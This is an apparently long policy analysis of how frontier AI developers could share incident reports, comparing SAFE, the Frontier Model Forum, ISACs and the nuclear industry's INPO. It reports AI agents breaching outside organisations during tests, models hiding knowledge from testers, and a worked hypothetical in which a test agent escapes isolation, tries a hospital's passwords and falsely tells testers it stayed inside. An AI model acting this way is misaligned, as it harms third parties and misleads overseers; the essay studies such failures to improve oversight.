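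This is consistent with Wei and Heim's finding that the prospect of a fine discourages frank accounts in other industries. But the FMF's members would have to file the compulsory reports, so they benefit from keeping that duty narrow. If near misses went only to the FMF, six companies could know about a dangerous pattern, and governments would not learn of it until one of them told them.

In the nuclear industry, INPO reduces this danger because it has a duty to make sure the NRC learns of reportable defects. The FMF's slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, describe the FMF as "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". Its members still have legal duties, but the slides describe no role for the FMF in making sure members meet them.

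The FMF also warned against deadlines so short that a company would have to explain an incident before understanding it. That is a reasonable objection to requiring a full report within two days, but not to requiring a short one. US nuclear plants send INPO a provisional record first and a complete one later.

The brief lists "affected parties" among those involved in incident response, but it has no separate category for telling an outside organisation, such as the hospital, that a developer's model has been in its systems.

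### SAFE

The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition, put its proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) out for comment on 4 August 2026. Under the proposal, notifying the victim comes first. Nvidia had announced the alliance in July, days after the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face became public. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs it. Hugging Face helped draft the proposal, along with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and others, according to the foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

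Under the draft, a member would have to report an incident if an AI system

- accessed or exploited somebody else's system without authorisation;
- breached confidential information;
- or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission.

Members would also report certain near misses. They would have to preserve the evidence, including the agent's instructions, actions and permissions. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes a clause under which "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A developer could explain that its agent had seemed to be in a simulation, but would still have to report the incident.

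The timetable below combines the deadlines that Axios and Cybersecurity Dive took from the draft.

| Deadline | What the member must do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify the organisations affected |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE an initial report in confidence |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, if security, legal and investigative constraints allow |
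| 90 days | Provide an update on repairs |

SAFE would analyse the reports for recurring failures and recommend ways to prevent them. Its reviews would cover the model, the people operating the system and the tools around it, so they could easily include the tired engineer's mistake. Where appropriate, SAFE could also publish tests and detection rules that any organisation could use.

Under the draft, SAFE would be governed independently, with no single company or part of the industry in control. Governments could take part as "non-controlling observers". SAFE would keep reports within a closed group but make the lessons public, which INPO mostly doesn't do.

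#### No immunity for members

SAFE would not protect a company from fines or lawsuits over a failure it reported. The draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", according to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*. A company that preserved its agent's records for SAFE might therefore have to hand them over to a victim who sues. That would help the victim, who may have no other way to prove what happened, but it gives the company a reason not to report incidents that nobody else has noticed.

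SAFE's backers model it on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots in the United States report errors and near misses in confidence. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, described using the system after he flew through the corner of a restricted airspace. An air traffic controller had told him to stay out, but another radio call drowned out part of the instruction and he thought he had been cleared to enter.

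The misunderstanding caused no harm, but it could have been fatal on a busier day. Accascina reported it because the report went to NASA, which doesn't regulate or employ pilots, and because prompt reporting gave him limited immunity for an unintentional violation. SAFE would offer its members neither an independent recipient for reports nor immunity. Its participants would run it, and Accascina found no public institution in the draft with a role like NASA's.

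Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared the software that records everything an agent does to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison fits crash investigation better than it fits the reporting system Accascina used, which depends on pilots choosing to admit something. A recorder can show what an agent did once somebody reports the incident, but it doesn't give a company a reason to report.

Justin Philip Flores pointed out another difference in a comment on Accascina's article. Air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar even if its pilot reports nothing, but an AI oversight body that relies on companies to volunteer evidence can't see what they leave out. He doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's incidents, and asked what SAFE could offer them instead. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where none exists.

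The alliance expects the security industry's habit of sharing to be enough to get companies to report. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but he spoke a week after the draft was published, before companies had any reports to file. Habit has not been enough in established sharing schemes, where many participants receive far more than they send.

The strongest reason to try is the value of near misses. When a researcher finds an ordinary software flaw, the manufacturer can issue a fix and everyone can refer to the flaw by number. An agent that reaches a system it shouldn't may have behaved differently the day before, and there may be nothing to fix in the usual sense. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said the most useful reports would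 be about agents that tested a boundary and failed to cross it, because nobody publishes those.

#### Who has joined

The alliance has more than 100 members, including Microsoft, Adobe, Dell and the French developer Mistral. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not members, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Microsoft also belongs to the FMF, but four of the FMF's six members would have no obligation to send SAFE anything.

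Those four may have stayed out for reasons besides secrecy. The alliance campaigns for open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt, and Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their most capable models closed. But OpenAI and Google signed the open letter in support of open-source AI that led to the alliance, so disagreement over openness can't fully explain why they stayed out.

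Mark Weatherford, who heads cybersecurity policy at Nvidia, said one reason for the alliance was the discussion of new AI laws in Washington, which Nvidia wanted "to get ahead of". That fits David Victor's observation that industries usually police themselves when a government is ready to do something worse. When asked whether members would share with rivals, Weatherford conceded that some would always consider whether sharing was best for their own company. He said hundreds more companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them.

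Adding members alone would not turn the SAFE draft into a working exchange. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a request for comments. In October, Weatherford defended the alliance by citing its membership rather than any reports its members had exchanged.

### Two other plans

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. It would have served banks and power companies that use AI at least as much as the companies that develop it.

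A year later, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still said someone needed to establish an AI-focused ISAC or an equivalent body. If the government's centre existed by then, it evidently wasn't doing this work for frontier developers. The paper recommends that such a body agree on what counts as an incident or near miss, hide contributors' identities, and set rules for when a report should be passed on. It also warns that developers will keep taking part only if they trust how the body makes decisions and get something useful from it.

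In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were planning a standards body. It could help them describe incidents in the same terms, which would make reports easier to compare. But for one company's warning to reach another, somebody would also need the job of collecting reports and sending them out.

### Reports the law requires

Frontier developers already have to report some incidents to governments.

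- **California** requires them to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary every year.
- **The European Union** requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for the first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

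California's definition leaves out many failures. It covers loss of control of a model only if somebody is killed or injured. It covers a model that deceives its developer only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and doesn't occur in a test designed to provoke it. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may well fall outside the definition.

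*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses reporting arrangements partly on whether they explicitly cover near misses and whether institutions formally pass on what they learn. The second criterion matters more to rival developers. California may forward reports to other parts of government, but its law provides no way to warn other developers, who would have to wait for the annual summary.

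### Who learned what in the summer of 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 tested all these channels, although SAFE didn't exist when they began. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, where developers store and exchange AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during tests, and Meta and Google later disclosed breaches.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 gives the dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery of it. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Flores's comment gives the date of OpenAI's announcement, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* covers a breach in Australia.

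| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people found out |
|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic's models breached three organisations during tests | Anthropic disclosed it publicly on 30 July |
| June | An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics | OpenAI found it in August while reviewing old records |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July |
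| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible | Its own investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack | A public announcement |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood, described the attack in detail | Published reports |
| 10 September | OpenAI told the Australian government about the June breach | An email to a public mailbox |

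Nobody has said publicly that the FMF's channel, or any other closed one, carried a warning about these breaches. Members keep what they share confidential, so a warning may have been sent without outsiders knowing. But every step that outsiders can trace went through a public announcement, a company's own records or, in Australia's case, an ordinary email.

The FMF's channel could hardly have helped Hugging Face or the Australian government directly, since neither is a member. OpenAI could have used it to warn Anthropic, Google and Meta to check their own tests, but OpenAI went public the day after it identified its agents, so a private warning would have reached those companies at most a day earlier.

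OpenAI's public announcement seems to have prompted Anthropic to check for similar incidents, as a closed channel is supposed to do. Flores, a website commenter who gave no source, wrote that Anthropic wasn't looking through its own logs for such incidents until OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic reported its breaches nine days after that disclosure, which fits his account. OpenAI deserves limited credit for openness, because Hugging Face had already disclosed that somebody had attacked it.

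The bigger missed chance came earlier, in April 2026. If Anthropic had noticed its models' first breach that month and told the other members, OpenAI could have checked its own tests before its agents reached the Australian portal in June or Hugging Face in July. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was a similar missed chance, except that the manufacturer and the regulator knew about that failure. Anthropic apparently didn't know it had anything to report, so a better channel between rivals would not have helped until somebody examined the logs.

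An earlier case, which Flores also described, suggests that publication isn't enough either. ROME, an agent that the Chinese company Alibaba was training, went beyond its intended limits. Staff first thought the alarm was an ordinary security incident and only later traced it to the agent. Alibaba disclosed this as an anecdote in a much longer research paper, and the press didn't pick it up for months. Any developer could have read the warning, but nobody had the job of finding it and sending it to the people running similar tests.

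The Australian breach is the clearest case of a company failing to pass on something it already knew. OpenAI identified the breach in August and wrote to the government on 10 September, at least ten days later. SAFE's deadline of four business days from discovery would have expired on 4 September even if OpenAI had found the breach on 31 August. SAFE would also have required OpenAI to notify the Australians as soon as possible.

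Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledged in October that the company should have been much faster. He said its review had involved 50 petabytes of data, with AI picking out material for people to examine. The size of the review helps explain why OpenAI did not find a June breach until August, but not why it waited until September to send an email. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the use of a public mailbox.

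Governments have since asked for faster warnings. Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said on 13 October that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert Singapore's agencies and organisations as soon as it was confident that an incident had occurred. He did not commit to a deadline but said OpenAI would support rules that set one.

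Lehane said that some governments want a thorough analysis before a company contacts them, while others want to know at once. A company could satisfy both by sending a short notice first and the analysis later. His promise lets OpenAI decide when it is confident enough to tell anyone. An organisation whose records an agent has been reading might reasonably want to be told while OpenAI is still unsure.

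## Whether these arrangements would work among AI developers

OpenAI's promise to warn governments leaves the company to find its own incidents and decide when it is sure of them. An AI version of INPO would send in people from outside the company to look for incidents. David Victor, a public policy professor, argued for such a body in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. Akhil Bhardwaj made a similar argument the following month in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*.

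### The case for copying INPO

Victor, who sits on an INPO advisory board but is not an employee, argues that people tend to confuse two functions of regulation. One is to learn about new risks and teach companies how to avoid the worst of them, and the other is to set binding rules and punish companies that break them. INPO does the teaching, and Victor credits it with making plants safer and more profitable. He thinks AI executives who call for regulation mostly want something similar. Some companies, and apparently the Trump administration, fear pointless restrictions so much that they oppose any intervention, but they might find it easier to accept a body that only reviews and teaches.

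He also thinks the reviewers have to be experts, because review by people who don't know what to look for can be worse than none. He would begin with a few big companies working in the United States and add others later.

Bhardwaj considers government regulation essential but thinks AI companies should act before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. He warns that an AI accident could shut down a power grid or a water system. Rees called nuclear operators hostages of one another because they feared that the public would blame them for another plant's accident. Bhardwaj uses the phrase for AI companies because he worries that if one takes a reckless step, the others will feel compelled to follow or will treat it as permission. A developer therefore has reason to want a common limit, but also to break it before its rivals do.

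*AI Security Priorities* consulted more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other specialists. They ranked the sharing of threats, incidents and security lessons second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing or sabotaging AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Protocols for auditing AI companies, which are closer to what INPO does, came seventh in importance. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell audits or tools for monitoring agents, and they disclosed that several recommendations could bring those companies business. Information sharing was not among the recommendations they named, so its ranking is easier to trust than the one for audits.

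In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), Rebecca Hersman calls for a government-run "AI threat fusion center" to combine what officials and developers know about people trying to misuse AI. Her main example is from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic restored access 18 days later, after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman argues that the government and Anthropic had no shared set of facts and improvised the rules.

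She expects more trouble with biological weapons, because attacks are rare, much of the information about would-be attackers is classified, and no established channel connects the government with the companies. A fusion centre would give developers information that an AI version of INPO could not, since none of them has it. But a developer would have to confide in a government that had just taken a competitor's product off the market.

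### Would one company's accident hurt the others?

Like nuclear operators, AI developers have some reason to expect to suffer for one another's accidents. The breaches of 2026 involved four developers, and Victor told KPBS that the companies may already face massive legal liability. A new law would also apply to careful and careless companies alike. According to Tam's *United States*, California already requires large developers to publish safety plans, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

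The government's removal of Anthropic's models in June is evidence on the other side, because for 18 days it gave Anthropic's customers a reason to try a competitor. As in the earlier worked example, a company that expects to gain customers from a rival's accident has less reason to share.

Victor doubts that any AI incident so far is serious enough to produce real self-regulation. The utilities founded INPO after part of a reactor core had melted, whereas AI developers would have to act out of fear of a future accident.

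AI developers also compete much more directly than the utilities did in 1979, when most of INPO's founders had their own territories. They sell to the same customers, who can switch quickly. Victor thinks this leaves any industry-wide scheme vulnerable to companies that stall. Competitors can still share information. Banks exchange indicators, and the utilities kept INPO going after deregulation, though by then they had almost twenty years of practice. Competition would probably limit what AI developers tell one another more than it would stop them from talking at all.

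### What a failure report gives away

A rival utility can learn almost nothing about selling cheaper electricity from a report that a pump broke. But a report that a model learned to fool its testers may show rival AI developers what the model can do, how it was trained and how close it is to release. The nuclear start-ups have a similar worry about INPO.

Some AI failures are less revealing. If a supposedly isolated test machine turns out to have an internet connection, the developer can warn its rivals without describing the model that used the connection. A closed circle could reasonably start by sharing failures of this kind.

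Such warnings would probably be useful to the recipients too. Within a few months, agents at more than one developer went beyond the limits of their tests, so lessons about isolating tests seem to apply across companies even if the models differ. Victor expects downloadable models to need different treatment from closed ones. After a warning, a developer can switch off a closed model, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

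Reviewers would also need criteria. INPO has spent decades refining its written objectives, whereas Wei and Heim found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025 and considered the investigation of such incidents immature. The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would write standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and are basing it on FINRA, through which US brokers regulate themselves.

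Standards are easiest to write when people already know what good practice looks like. Victor told KPBS that nuclear experience is mostly about operating a technology safely, while some of the risk in AI comes from inventing it. He would look to other fields for help with that part, and gave genetic engineering as an example of a similar risk. A reviewer can check whether engineers followed their procedure for isolating a test, but perhaps nobody knows whether the procedure will contain the next model. The nuclear industry had a milder version of this problem at Davis-Besse, where everyone relied on the same wrong assumption about dry acid.

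### Enough reviewers

Large AI developers could supply enough reviewers unless reviews had to be frequent. INPO borrows hundreds of people a year, but it has dozens of plants to visit. Suppose six developers are each reviewed every two years by a team of 20, with half its members lent by rivals. That makes three reviews and 30 lent reviewers a year, or five per company, which is easy for a large company. If models change so fast that each developer needs a review every quarter, the group needs 24 reviews and 240 lent reviewers a year, or 40 per company, which would be a strain.

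Victor sees a different obstacle: few companies will want to part with key employees or risk losing their intellectual property. He would instead hire engineers who care about keeping AI under control and pay them enough to stay, so that no competitor's employee would be sent to look at an unreleased model. But INPO values lent staff most for their up-to-date experience and for the good ideas they take back to their own companies. Hired reviewers would have no company of their own to take ideas back to, and their experience would go out of date, probably within a year or two in this field.

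### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to having them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

Victor thinks these evaluators would do a job similar to INPO's but lack the independence the job needs. INPO's own managers lead its teams, and a utility can't choose a more lenient team. In AI, companies either test their own models or choose who tests them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The paper proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them from voluntary developer fees, and assign them to developers.

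Unlike lent peers, embedded evaluators wouldn't work for a competitor, so a developer could show them more, and they would be there on ordinary days. At Peach Bottom, the engineers on shift noticed what INPO's visiting teams had missed, but nobody acted until the engineers went to the NRC. At Davis-Besse, the resident NRC inspector knew about the boric acid and didn't tell his supervisor. An evaluator inside an AI company would need to recognise a problem when she sees it and have someone outside the company to tell.

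An outside evaluator working inside an AI developer would spread fewer lessons than a reviewer lent to INPO by another nuclear plant, who goes home and changes how her own plant works. If one evaluation group worked inside several developers, it might notice the same failure at more than one of them, but only if its contracts let its staff share their findings with each other.

### An insurer and a regulator

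No insurer has the influence over AI developers that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited has over nuclear plants. Lawsuits are the closest substitute, and Victor expects growing liability to push companies to organise themselves. But a court usually acts years after the harm, while the nuclear insurer can charge a plant more as soon as its rating drops. An insurer would also struggle to set a premium for a disaster that has never happened.

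Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the US government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly, whoever is president. There is evidence for this. Taha reported in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body* that President Trump has dismissed calls to curb AI as "hoaxes". Stan reported that the three companies planning the standards body originally wanted federal oversight of it, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Bills in Congress that would require audits and incident reports have not become law.

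The administration has a voluntary accord with six companies. On 3 December the White House said they had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and would aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies would hire the auditors themselves, a weakness Victor also sees in embedded evaluators.

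The withdrawal of Anthropic's models shows that the government can still act drastically. But Hersman describes the way it did so as seemingly punitive and arbitrary, and a threat like that does little to support self-regulation. Companies have a reason to police themselves if good conduct makes intervention less likely, but if they can't tell what triggers it, they may do better to spend their money on lobbying.

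### Who would belong

The small number of frontier developers favours these arrangements more than any other condition. Victor points out that a few companies control most of the frontier market, so a consortium could start small and still matter. A small group can also credibly threaten to cut off a member that hides its failures, which a centre with 5,000 members can't.

But Victor also says that self-regulation will fail unless all the big companies take part, and so far they have joined different groups. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning the standards body, and they are the only companies in all three groups. The FMF's six members include Amazon and Microsoft. The accord's six signatories include Nvidia and SpaceX but not Amazon or Microsoft. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised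 Trump against the standards body.

Membership may also be less stable than it was for the utilities. Victor warns that the longer developers wait, the more newcomers there could be, in China and elsewhere. Even INPO, which is more than four decades old, is having trouble recruiting start-ups.

### The cartel charge

In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them (CNA, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*). Two days later, he said that Amodei's call to loosen antitrust restrictions should raise red flags, and that solutions should come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety,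 Cohere CEO says*).

Cohere competes with these companies, so Gomez has a commercial interest in the argument. But Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is also suspicious. He said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

Altman replied in effect that coordination would calm the public. He told a conference it was great for companies to want to come together and "make sure we have enough time to do this safely." That is unlikely to reassure Gomez, because competitors who agree to take more time are agreeing to release products later. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, gave a more useful answer. He said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and don't need an exemption if they do, because antitrust law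 doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security.

Gomez's charge is much stronger against developers setting standards together than against their sharing safety warnings. If OpenAI warns Google that a test server leaks, neither company produces less, and Cohere's only loss is that it doesn't get the warning. If the big developers decide which auditors are acceptable and customers come to expect a certified model, Cohere could lose sales because of rules its rivals wrote. A sharing group could answer much of the objection by publishing its admission criteria and sending safety warnings to non-members. Altman has said that the industry should have "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents, and if developers acted on that, small companies could read the reports too.

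### When the model is the culprit

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 defines threats to cover unauthorised efforts to harm a system or the information on it. Congress had outside attackers in mind, but the definition doesn't require the attacker to be human. The table applies it to reports that one AI developer might send another. These readings are inferred from the text, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

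| What the report describes | Does the Act protect it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider tried to steal a model | Yes | This is an ordinary attack |
| An agent guessed a password and entered a hospital's computers | Probably | The agent made an unauthorised effort against a computer system |
| An agent exceeded its instructions on the developer's own computers | Arguable | It depends on whether the agent got past a control that protects the system |
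| A model hid its knowledge of dangerous biology from testers | Probably not | The model deceived people but threatened no computer system |
| The developer will delay the model until it has fixed the problem | No | This is a business plan |

The Act therefore helps least with deception, which may be the failure rivals most need to hear about. If a model can pass a safety test by pretending to be ignorant, other developers' tests may have the same weakness.

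A developer that shares a report outside the Act's scope loses the Act's antitrust exemption and its protection against lawsuits for sharing, though the sharing isn't illegal in itself. A Mondaq article treats incident reports, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques as similar to ordinary cybersecurity sharing. It sees more antitrust risk in discussing capabilities, release dates, investment in training and the pace of innovation. A developer could reduce the risk by explaining how the model misled its testers and leaving out how capable it was in biology.

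Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, has said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. The department is reportedly considering new guidance, and a company can already ask it to review a specific plan. Guidance would reassure lawyers, but it can't create an exemption or stop a competitor from suing. Only Congress could extend the Act to models that deceive their testers.

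### One near miss under three designs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to break into a copy of a company's network. The copy is supposed to be isolated, but the test machines can reach a server that supplies software updates. The agent uses that server to reach the login page of a real hospital. It tries two passwords, neither of which works, and stops. In its summary for the testers, it writes that it stayed inside the test network. An alarm should have sounded, but an engineer on a tight schedule had muted it two weeks earlier. Three days after the test, a colleague reads the raw log and finds the two attempts.

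Under a relay like an ISAC, the developer sends a report to a central office on day 5. Its lawyers quickly approve the description of the server and the pattern to look for in logs. They hesitate over the false summary, because the Act may not cover it, and delete the mention of the muted alarm. The office removes the developer's name and sends the warning out on day 6. By day 7 a rival has searched its own logs and found that its agents had used the same way out.

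Under reviews like INPO's, nothing happens until a team arrives. If teams come every two years and the near miss is equally likely to happen at any point between visits, the average wait is a year. But the reviewers ask for raw logs and compare them with the agents' summaries. When they find the false summary, they ask why no alarm went off and learn that engineers have muted alarms on several other systems. They tell the chief executive everything and later send the other members a general warning.

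If a labelled bulletin is the only arrangement, the developer's security chief writes to her counterparts herself on day 5. She marks the page about the server GREEN and the page about the false summary AMBER, and she mentions the alarm only on a call marked RED. The GREEN page can reach security staff at small developers and at the hospital. The AMBER page can't go to the contractor who runs a rival's test network unless she allows it.

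| | Relay | Review | Labelled bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns first | Security staff at member companies | The developer's chief executive | People the security chief knows |
| When | Day 6 | After a year, on average | Day 5 |
| The open server | Members get full details | The developer gets full details | Anyone in the security community may read about it |
| The false summary | Perhaps | Yes | Only recipients, and colleagues and clients who need it |
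| The muted alarm | No | Yes, with its causes | Only those on the call |
| Does anyone check that recipients acted? | No | Yes, at the next visit | No |

If nobody reads the raw log, the relay and the bulletin carry no warning, because the developer doesn't know it has one to give. Only the reviewers could then find the problem. If the developer has run 1,000 tests since the last visit and the reviewers check 50 at random, they have a 5 per cent chance of checking the one where the problem occurred. If agents had used the open server in 20 of those tests, the chance of catching at least one would be about 64 per cent. Reviews are therefore much better at finding repeated problems than single events. An evaluator who worked at the company all year could check more logs, and sooner.

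All three designs also leave out the hospital, whose records show two failed logins from an unfamiliar address. Reports from outsiders can add useful information. In research that Wei and Heim cite on collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the Federal Aviation Administration's database and added details to another 7 per cent. If the hospital could report the failed logins to the same office as the developers, an analyst there might trace the address and ask the developer to read its logs again.
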